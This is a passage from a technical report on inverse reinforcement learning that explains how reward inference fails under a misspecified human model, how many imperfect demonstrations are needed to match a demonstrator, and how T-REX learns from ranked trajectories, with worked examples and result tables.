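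For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Several quite different pairs of planner and reward function therefore fit a walker who always takes the detour around the rug.

| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Outputs the detour whatever the reward | She wants nothing and takes the detour anyway |
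| 1 for each action she takes, 0 for all others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| −1 for each action she takes, 0 for all others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |
| The intended reward with its signs reversed | Her real planner, with the sign of its input reversed | She longs to tread on the rug and consistently fails |

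All four predict her behaviour perfectly. Watching her in many more rooms need not help, because the same constructions work there.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits her behaviour contains her policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The first three pairs in the table add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the minimum. The fourth adds two minus signs to the intended pair, so simplicity can't separate what she wants from its opposite. This holds for any reasonable programming language, although someone could contrive a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol. Counting the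 program's running time as well does not solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their reason is the amount of detail that the intended pair has to record. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the demonstrator's behaviour alone may not determine these details. If the conjecture is false, preferring simpler pairs might eliminate the first three pairs, but the reversed one would remain.

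The result rules out a program that infers what people want from only their behaviour and a preference for simplicity, but not one that also assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation can't supply them. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. One such assumption is that the demonstrator errs less than half the time. This is enough to choose an interpretation of the 60–40 split, but the interpretation is wrong for the demonstrator above.

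Other evidence can also help, such as behaviour recorded when the learner already knows the reward, or the reasoning behind a decision. In one example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls. She may want the money, or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The call fits both motives, but someone who could inspect her reasoning, and knew what each part of it stood for, would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

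### How wrong the model can be

In practice, a learner assumes a planner, and it matters how wrong that assumption can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this question for the three usual behaviour models, assuming unlimited data.

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to errors about how the demonstrator chooses actions. She doesn't have to follow its exponential formula. The learner still infers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if, in every state, she takes the best actions with the highest probability and every other action with some probability above zero. With two options, for example, picking the better one 60% of the time is enough, but picking it 40% of the time is not.

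Some uses of a reward function also require it to rank all the other policies correctly, for instance when the best policy is unavailable. The Boltzmann-rational model then works only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though β can have any value. The causal entropy model likewise allows an error only in the weight on randomness, and the model that assumes perfect optimality allows no error.

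None of the three models of the demonstrator tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved this only for a learner that must find exactly the optimal policies, and they expected that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that nothing guarantees this. It measures the distance between two reward functions after removing differences in overall scale, in potential shaping, and in how reward is distributed among an action's outcomes. A distance of 0 means that both rank every policy the same way, and the maximum is 1. If the discount factor or the belief about where actions lead is even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee that the distance between the learned and true reward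 functions is below 0.5, at which they are nearly unrelated.

Potential shaping shows how such a small error can matter (this illustration is the author's own). A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 cannot distinguish a reward R from R + 0.98·Φ(next) − Φ(current), because the added terms cancel along every route. If someone then optimises the learned reward with the true discount factor of 0.97, the terms no longer cancel, and 0.01·Φ(next) is left over at every step. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this leftover can outweigh everything in R.

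Small errors in the observed policy cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy is slightly off. Someone who very slightly likes the rug and someone who very slightly dislikes it both walk almost at random, so a tiny bias or an unlucky sample can make one look like the other.

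These theorems concern the worst case over all possible reward functions. A learner may do much better on the ones that people actually have.

### Small model errors and small reward errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a worst-case result and a result for better-behaved problems. The learner represents the reward with parameters θ and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. The error in the demonstrator model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, which is 0 when the two are identical. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

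Hong and colleagues construct a worst case for any task with continuous actions, any set of recorded demonstrations and any assumed model of the demonstrator. The demonstrator's actual policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, and the recorded actions are the ones she is most likely to take. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, so the error can be arbitrarily large if the range of candidates is wide enough.

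In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the range is better. The demonstrator's θ is close to 0, but she greatly overrates actions in a narrow interval around 1. The learner sees her choose 1 and concludes that θ is close to 1. Such a demonstrator is constructed after the fact to fit the recorded actions, and the intervals she overrates have to become narrower as more actions are recorded. If she acted again, she would rarely repeat the recorded actions, because her bias covers so little of the range. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a fixed demonstrator who keeps supplying data.

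Their second result needs two assumptions. There must be a single best-fitting reward, which sets aside reward ambiguity. And the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0, under both the true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃. Roughly, this means that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch back to vanilla. The error in the inferred parameters θ̃ then satisfies

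E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where θ* is the true reward and the average on the right is over the states that she visits.

With unlimited data, the learner moves from θ* to θ̃ because θ̃ fits the demonstrator's behaviour better. It can't fit better than her own policy does, so the improvement is at most the divergence on the right. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d changes the fit by at least (c/2)·d², which limits d. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound, which describes only the systematic part of the error. The bound is on the squared distance, so to halve the guaranteed distance, the model's divergence has to fall to a quarter.

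The bound also depends heavily on c. For the two-option Boltzmann demonstrator from the last section, c can't exceed the information per choice, so the factor 2/c is at least 4.6 at β = 2.4 and 440 at β = 10. A wrong model can therefore do more damage when the demonstrator is nearly perfect.

The curvature assumption can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

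They also bound the divergence itself when the demonstrator has the wrong discount factor γ* and the learner assumes γ̃:

KL ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, which excludes practically nothing. The formula is more useful for showing that the error grows in proportion to the mistake than for predicting its size.

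Their experiments suggest that the error is usually much smaller. In three gridworlds, a demonstrator could head past lava for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner did not know the goal's value, and 30% of moves went astray. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and took the dangerous route too readily. Others discounted future reward too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal rose gradually with the divergence between policies. The error also rose gradually in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There the learner had to infer the pad's location from pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished training.

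Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modeled the demonstrator as a mixture of a near-optimal policy and this imitation policy. As the imitation policy's share rose, the error in the inferred reward fell. This result is encouraging, but the test was not hard, because the improved models contained the policy that the learner was trying to interpret. A researcher who builds a model from psychological theory would not have that policy to include.

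Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. A very weak liking for the rug and a very weak dislike of it are close by that measure, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including those with enormous shaping terms. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner knows everything about the reward except one number, so shaping cannot do harm. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards may remove the worst cases. For example, if only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because discounting no longer affects which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

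### A wrong rationality coefficient

β is the exception in these theorems. A learner that has plenty of data and is free to rescale the reward can absorb a wrong β that way and still rank policies correctly.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) compared three ways of learning a reward from only five pieces of feedback in simulated gridworlds. One learner always assumed β = 1, one knew the true β, and one first estimated β from feedback on four known rewards. When the demonstrator was much noisier than β = 1 implies, the learner that assumed β = 1 did considerably worse than the other two, which did about equally well. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it.

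The walker with the muddy shoes shows why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose she once mistakenly takes the straight route, which returns 3 less than the detour. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 gives this choice a probability of 43% under her true reward. At β = 1, the probability is 5%, and at β = 10 it is about one in ten trillion, so a single mistake leads the learner to reject her true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially in the assumed β whenever the person makes a suboptimal choice. If she never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β, and a low value only leaves the learner less certain. They recommend erring toward a low β.

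Estimating β also helped with some systematic errors. It improved on the default for demonstrators who were short-sighted or who gave too much weight to the best moment of a trajectory, although a learner with the exact model of the bias often did much better. It made no difference for optimistic demonstrators. A good fit did not guarantee a good inference, because a Boltzmann model could imitate an extremely short-sighted demonstrator very closely with almost any reward.

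The choice of β matters more when a learner combines several kinds of feedback. A person may demonstrate a task clumsily but still be good at saying which of two trajectories is better, so the two kinds of feedback have different values of β. A learner that uses one value for both can no longer make up for the error by rescaling the reward, because no single scale suits both. As a result, it gives the demonstrations too much weight relative to the comparisons.

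The assumed β also affects which type of feedback the learner requests. Ghosal and colleagues let the learner choose between demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. Even when all three had the same β, demonstrations were the most informative for a careful person and comparisons for a careless one. A careless demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of trajectories, many of which reveal little, whereas the learner can select two trajectories that make a comparison informative.

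In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A learner that assumed β was 1 for all three did worse mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, and the default β was too high for every kind. Most of the loss then came from misreading the answers.

Seven people then gave feedback in the same gridworlds, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β for each kind of feedback helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It was particularly helpful when the learner chose what feedback to ask for. The sample was small, and the method needs people to pursue a reward that the experimenter assigns, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to arrange outside the laboratory.

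### Options the person never had

A learner can have the right β and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull one that contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

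Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four gridworlds with lava, a goal and a penalty for each step. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted her choice as if it came from another. They ran 24 trials for each way the two sets could differ. Regret is how much less return the robot got than a robot that knew the right set, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

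| The robot's mistake | Did she have the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one mistake into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero when both orders are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

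A few trials with very high regret, including one that reached 24.7, account for most of the high mean in the last row. Typically in these trials, every route open to the person is bad, and she takes the least bad one. The robot wrongly believes that she could have taken several better routes and doesn't know about the worse ones she rejected. Her choice therefore looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that she likes lava and long walks, when she actually dislikes both. Including every route she really had in the robot's set limits the error, because the set then contains the worse routes she rejected.

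For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a set that is too large rather than too small, but that isn't always safe. In a fifth gridworld, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava, while the robot's set also contained a route that avoided lava and ended elsewhere. The extra route led to a regret of 0.666, because the robot assumed she had considered it and decided against it.

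## How many imperfect demonstrations are needed to match the demonstrator

The learners in the last section all assumed something about how the demonstrator chooses, and if that assumption was wrong, more data could make them more confident in a wrong answer. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with one about the reward and sets a lower target of doing about as well as the demonstrator.

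In their model, the learner sees m questions drawn at random, each with one answer from the demonstrator. A reward function r(x, y) between 0 and 1 says how good answer y is for question x. The learner has a list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one, but it never finds out which one that is, and nobody scores its answers. The demonstrator can behave in any way at all, and her suboptimality gap is Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations, the learner has to reach

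V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) − ε,

where V is the average true reward on new questions.

Joshi and colleagues have language models in mind, since a mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in method or wording. But the results also apply to tasks with many steps if the outcome of every action is certain, because a whole sequence of actions then counts as one answer. For example, the question could be a layout of the room with the rug, and the answer a whole route across it.

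The list of candidates can be very long, because the number of demonstrations needed depends on its length only through the logarithm. If a reward function has P adjustable parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32P) versions of it, so log₂ N is at most 32P.

### Where maximum likelihood goes wrong

Joshi and colleagues show that the obvious approach, maximum likelihood, can fail even with only two candidates and a demonstrator who is never wrong. In this approach, the learner acts on the candidate that makes the demonstrator's answers most probable.

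Suppose there is one question and two candidate sets of correct answers, one with 100 answers and the other with 101. The larger set is the true one. The sets share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. A learner that expects her to pick evenly among the correct answers gives each demonstration a probability of 1/100 under the smaller set and 1/101 under the larger, so it prefers the smaller. After 1,000 demonstrations, the odds favour the smaller set by about 21,000 to one. The learner then picks evenly among the answers in that set and is right 1% of the time, whereas repeating the demonstrator's answer would have been right every time.

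The assumption that the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers is false here. Allowing for every way of picking among them leads to a different failure. Suppose one candidate accepts only the answer 0 to every question, the other accepts both 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to the questions in the data and 1 to all others fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it. If only 0 is correct, then for any number of demonstrations, a large enough population of questions makes this policy wrong almost every time.

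Maximum likelihood works when the learner has a short list of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. If the demonstrator is also optimal, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. But a list of policies is again a model of the demonstrator, which may be wrong. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for optimal demonstrators, assuming a short list of rewards is weaker than assuming a short list of policies. Replacing each policy with a reward that counts everything the policy ever does as correct gives an equally short list of rewards. The reverse is impossible in general, because infinitely many policies are optimal under a single reward function that accepts several answers.

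### Hedging between candidate rewards

Their own learning rule goes through the demonstrations once. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the rule picks the answer with the highest weighted total reward across the candidates, then updates the weights based on the demonstrator's answer.

The simplest version is for answers that are either right or wrong and a demonstrator who is always right.

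| What the candidate accepts | New weight |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator's answer and the learner's | Unchanged |
| The demonstrator's answer but not the learner's | Doubled |
| Not the demonstrator's answer | Zero |

In an example with the author's own numbers, the learner starts with 1,000 candidates, each with a weight of 1. It picks an answer that 600 of them accept. The demonstrator gives a different answer, which 500 accept, including 200 that accept both. The learner eliminates the 500 candidates that reject the demonstrator's answer, leaves the weight of the 200 unchanged, and doubles the weight of the 300 that accept only the demonstrator's answer. The total weight falls from 1,000 to 800.

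The learner doubles the weight of those 300 candidates even though nobody has told it that its answer was wrong. If one of them is the true reward, the learner has just made a mistake, and the larger weight makes it less likely to make another. The total weight never rises. The learner picked the answer with the most weight behind it, so the candidates it eliminates, which accept only its answer, weigh at least as much as those it doubles, which accept only the demonstrator's. The weight of the true reward doubles with every mistake and can't exceed the total, which began at N. With M mistakes, 2^M ≤ N, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine when N is 1,000.

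Joshi and colleagues prove that a plain majority vote among the surviving candidates can make about N/2 mistakes in bad cases.

A candidate reward gains weight when the learner has been neglecting it, even if the data provide no new evidence for it, so the weights are not beliefs about which reward is true. The learner aims to do well under every candidate at once and never settles on one. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish the method from IRL.

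With an imperfect demonstrator, one bad answer must not eliminate the true reward, so the learner makes smaller changes:

new weight = old weight × (1 + η)^(learner's shortfall) × (1 − η)^(demonstrator's shortfall).

Under a given candidate, an answer's shortfall is the highest reward available for that question minus the reward for that answer. The step size η is at most ½. After training, the learner answers each new question with a policy picked at random from the m policies it used during training.

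This closely resembles Syed and Schapire's game, with candidate rewards in place of features. Joshi and colleagues believe that the older method could be adapted to their problem, but its guarantee would require a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε², even if the demonstrator were perfect.

### What the demonstrator's mistakes cost

Up to a constant factor, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

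m = (log N + log 1/δ)/ε + Δ·(log N + log 1/δ)/ε².

The first term is the number of demonstrations needed to learn from a perfect demonstrator, and the second is how many more are needed because of an imperfect one's mistakes. The table leaves out the constant and uses N = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Demonstrator's gap Δ | First term | Second term | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 0 | about 200 |
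| 0.05 | 198 | 198 | about 400 |
| 0.2 | 198 | 792 | about 990 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1,981 | about 2,180 |

The terms are equal when Δ = ε, so a demonstrator whose gap Δ is smaller than the accuracy ε the learner needs is almost as useful as a perfect one. Halving ε doubles the number of demonstrations needed at Δ = 0 and nearly quadruples it at Δ = 0.5.

These figures show how the required number of demonstrations grows with Δ, but they don't indicate how much data to collect. With the constants from the proof, the guarantee requires more than 3,000 demonstrations at Δ = 0 and more than 150,000 at Δ = 0.2.

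The second term comes from the choice of step size. For any sequence of m questions, Joshi and colleagues prove that the learner's total shortfall is at most 1 + 2η times the demonstrator's, plus (log₂ N)/η. Her total is about mΔ, so per question the learner falls behind her by at most about

2ηΔ + (log₂ N)/(ηm).

If the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the first part is zero, so the learner can keep η at ½ and the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If she does make mistakes, a large η makes the learner adjust too much in response to them, while a small η makes it learn slowly. The best choice of η leaves a difference of √(8Δ·log₂ N/m), and reducing that to ε takes 8Δ·log₂ N/ε² demonstrations.

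The learner needs an upper bound on Δ to choose η. A bound of 1 is always safe, but it gives only the guarantee for the worst possible demonstrator. The learner can use less data with a good demonstrator only if someone knows in advance that she is good.

In Abbeel and Ng's result, the number of trajectories needed is proportional to 1/ε², however far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. This is compatible with the result of Joshi and colleagues, which requires on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations from poor demonstrators and fewer from good ones.

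### Why the extra cost is unavoidable

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no cleverer method could avoid the term in Δ/ε². For every N, there is a list of N rewards on which any learner needs at least a constant times

(log N + log 1/δ)/ε + (Δ/ε²)·[log 1/δ + log(1 + Nε²/(Δ + ε)²)]

demonstrations. They prove this for ε and δ up to 1/64. It matches the upper bound, apart from constants, if N is at least (1 + Δ/ε)⁴ or if log 1/δ is at least log N. Otherwise, a gap remains in how the cost depends on N. The lower bound is also for the hardest lists, and some are much easier. If every candidate accepts every answer, the learner needs no demonstrations.

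Their example has one question and two possible answers, a and b, one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that guesses is right half the time, which is 2ε below her accuracy, so to come within ε it has to find out which answer she favours. At ε = 0.05, she is right 60% of the time, and about 150 demonstrations are enough to identify her favourite with 95% confidence (by Hoeffding's inequality). At ε = 0.005, she is right 51% of the time, and the same bound requires about 15,000 demonstrations, a hundred times as many for an ε ten times smaller.

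A rough calculation shows why Δ multiplies this number of demonstrations. Suppose only a fraction q of the questions are hard like this and she answers the rest perfectly, so her gap Δ is about q/2. For the same overall loss of 2ε, her bias on the hard questions must be 2ε/q. Detecting it takes about (q/ε)² hard questions, and since only a fraction q of all questions are hard, the total is about q/ε² demonstrations. A perfect demonstrator has no such biases to detect, and each of her answers rules out every candidate under which that answer is wrong.

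### Matching her without surpassing her

All these numbers are how many demonstrations the learner needs to perform at most ε worse than the demonstrator. Collecting two million demonstrations instead of 2,180 doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform the demonstrator.

If Δ can be anything, a learner that always gives the demonstrator's more frequent answer can do worse than the demonstrator. In the two-answer example, where the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, the learner would be right every time. But the last section described someone who picks the worse option 60% of the time, and her record looks exactly the same. A learner that followed the same policy with her would never be right, while she is right 40% of the time.

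Only a policy that gives each answer about as often as the demonstrator does comes close to her level both when she is usually right and when she is usually wrong. The rule of Joshi and colleagues produces such a policy (this derivation is the report author's own). Whenever the learner answers b, the candidate that favours a gains weight, and vice versa. The learner therefore switches between answers until these gains balance the losses from the demonstrator's answers, which happens when it gives each answer as often as she does. It stays at her level without having to determine which case holds.

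If Δ is known to be at most 0.4, the second case is impossible and the learner could safely give the more frequent answer every time. It can also do better than the demonstrator where the candidate rewards agree, for instance if they all rate another answer above hers. That improvement comes from the list of rewards, much as Syed and Schapire's improvement over the bad driver came from the signs of the features.

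### Returning more than one answer

The learner doesn't need the extra demonstrations if it can return two answers and receive the better one's reward. In the two-answer example, it returns both a and b, so it is always right without seeing any demonstrations.

Chakraborty and Ma prove that this works in general. If the learner returns k ≥ 2 answers, then

m = (3·log N/log k + 3·log 1/δ + 1)/ε

demonstrations are enough, whatever the demonstrator's gap. With N = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 800 for two answers and 380 for ten, including the constants. Apart from those constants, no method can do better on the hardest lists, even with an optimal demonstrator.

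Their rule again keeps a weight for each candidate. When answers are either right or wrong, it first picks the answer accepted by the candidates with the most total weight, then does the same among the candidates that reject that answer, and so on. The rule multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 + k/4 if the candidate accepts the demonstrator's answer but none of the learner's, and by ¾ if it accepts one of the learner's answers but not the demonstrator's. For rewards between 0 and 1, the rule splits each candidate into a series of pass-or-fail tests at increasing thresholds.

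The learner picks its answers so that the candidates only it satisfies weigh at least k times as much as those only the demonstrator satisfies. The total weight therefore can't rise, despite the large increases after misses. With two answers, a miss multiplies a candidate's weight by 1.5 and a win multiplies it by 0.75, so a miss and a win together raise the weight. As a result, when N is 1,000, the learner can have at most 17 more misses than wins under the true reward, no matter how many questions it sees. With one answer, the factors would be 1.25 and 0.75, so a miss and a win together would lower the weight, and the surplus of misses could grow with the number of questions.

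The comparison favours the learner because its best of k attempts is judged against the demonstrator's single attempt. A person or program also has to identify the best attempt. That is realistic when a user can test a computer program or software can check a proof, but the walker can't take two routes and keep the better one. In the two-answer example, whoever picks the better answer gives the learner the same information that it gets only slowly from demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma do not analyse what happens if the person or program picking the best attempt makes mistakes.

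Both methods need a lot of computation. A direct implementation of Joshi and colleagues' rule stores and updates a weight for every candidate. One extra 32-bit parameter adds at most 32 to log₂ N but can multiply the number of weights by about four billion. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could be practical but leave open how well they would work.

### Recovering the rewards is a harder problem

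None of the bounds for matching the demonstrator include the number of possible questions and answers. That number matters a great deal for a learner that tries to recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Demonstrators of different skill can shrink this set, but the results below are for a single demonstrator.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick any state, action and time step and observe where the action leads. The learner succeeds if every reward function in the true set has one in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in any entry, and the reverse. In the hardest environments with S states, A actions and H time steps, it needs on average at least

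(1/1024)·(H³SA/ε²)·(½·log 1/δ + S/5)

observations. For a room of ten by ten tiles, with four directions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, that comes to about 6.8 million. Doubling the number of tiles raises it to about 26 million.

The bound counts queries to the environment, not demonstrations, so it applies even if the learner already knows what the demonstrator would do in every state. Her choice shows that her action is at least as good as the alternatives, but what this implies about the reward depends on which states the alternatives lead to. The learner has to find out where each action leads in every state.

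A learner can need just as many demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, consider a task with S states, two actions and only one step. The reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second in every state, so the learner only has to find θ, a number between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If she takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 makes her behaviour optimal. A learner that has not seen what she does in every state can't tell these cases apart, so it needs at least S queries about her behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same for demonstrators whose gap lies within any known range below 1.

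The learner can nearly match the demonstrator in this task with very little data. Suppose all S states are equally common and she takes the first action in all but one of them. A policy that always takes the first action falls short of her performance by at most 1/S, for any θ. With a million states, the learner can come within a millionth of her performance after a few demonstrations and still need a million queries to recover the reward set.

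Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the feasible set is too strict. Suppose a demonstrator chooses a muffin over a cake. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, while another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right. They propose scoring a reward function by how much less reward the demonstrator earns under it than the best policy would, which is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second.

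This score is much easier to estimate. If the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in d known features, the number of environment observations their algorithm needs grows with d², not with the number of states. But the score does not resolve reward ambiguity, since a reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect score of 0.

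## Learning from ranked poor trajectories: T-REX

Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It learns a reward function that fits the ranking and then trains a policy on that reward. The method builds on the fact that a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrator's behaviour but cannot account for one attempt being better than another.

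### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX picks two trajectories at random and cuts a segment of the same length from each. It labels the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. A neural network gives every state s a number r̂(s), and the sum of these numbers over a segment is the segment's predicted return, R̂. Training adjusts the network to minimise

L = −Σ log [exp(R̂(better)) / (exp(R̂(better)) + exp(R̂(worse)))],

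where the sum runs over all the pairs of segments. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with β = 1. The training needs no access to the environment and no record of the demonstrator's actions, only the states she passed through. Once the network can predict the ranking, T-REX freezes it and trains a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂ as the reward.

Twelve trajectories form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, but they yield thousands of pairs of segments. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good segment of a poor trajectory can be paired with a bad segment of a better one. For most of their video games, Brown and colleagues therefore started the segment from the better trajectory no earlier in the game than the segment from the worse one. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stages of a bad one, and it favours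 rewards that grow as the player makes progress.

Under the zero reward, every segment has a predicted return of 0, so each label has a probability of ½ and adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. Any other constant reward gives the same loss, since the two segments are equally long. A reward that predicts the ranking at all has a lower loss.

A policy trained from a ranking can also do better than the best trajectory in it. Suppose the walker with the muddy shoes makes three walks of equal length, which cross 6, 4 and 2 tiles of a larger rug, and ranks them in that order from worst to best (the example is the author's own). A penalty of 1 per rug tile fits the ranking, with a total loss of 0.27 over the three pairs, compared with 2.08 for the zero reward. Under this penalty, avoiding the rug is better than all three walks, so a policy trained with it goes around the rug.

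The ranking is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't guarantee it. If all three walks cross the same two tiles at the edge of the rug, a reward that penalises every rug tile has the same loss as one that exempts those two, and a policy trained on the second might keep crossing the edge. Which reward the network learns depends on whether it treats all rug tiles alike, and the ranking contains no information about that. A later section describes constructed problems in which ranking-based methods keep a constant error.

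### Walking robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The goal for each was to move forward as fast as possible. For each robot, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained it for 500 steps, saved a copy every 5 steps and recorded one trajectory from each copy. T-REX received only the worst of these trajectories, ranked by true return.

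The table shows the distance travelled. For comparison, Brown and colleagues ran two imitation methods that do not use the ranking. BCO estimates the demonstrator's actions from the states and copies them, and GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

| Robot | Trajectories | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | Better of BCO and GAIL |
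|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 |

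Agents trained on the true reward reached 199 with HalfCheetah, 16 with Hopper and 182 with Ant. T-REX almost matched the Hopper result, even with the nine worst trajectories. On HalfCheetah, it travelled nearly four times as far as the best of the nine worst trajectories, but it still crawled like the demonstrator, only faster. It learned a near-optimal gait only from the set of 24.

We can't tell from these results whether T-REX improved because the trajectories were better or because there were more of them, since each larger set contains the smaller one plus some better trajectories. Larger sets also didn't always help. T-REX did worse on Hopper with 12 trajectories than with 9. On Ant, it had 40 trajectories, which form 780 pairs, but still fell far short of the best trajectory, and the learned reward was only loosely related to the true one.

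Two further details make the successes less striking. The policy's reward included the simulator's standard penalty for using force, although that penalty alone did not make the robots walk. GAIL, which uses no ranking, also travelled farther than the best demonstration in all three Hopper tests, so a ranking isn't always necessary to beat the demonstrator.

The column "ranked by time" shows the results when Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with the order in which the agent produced the trajectories during training. This assumes only that the agent improved with practice. The results were similar in most of the tests, though clearly worse for the largest Hopper and Ant sets. The test still relied on the true reward, because Brown and colleagues used true returns to choose which trajectories to include. The next section explains other methods, which produce a ranking without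 a human by adding noise to a policy.

### Atari games

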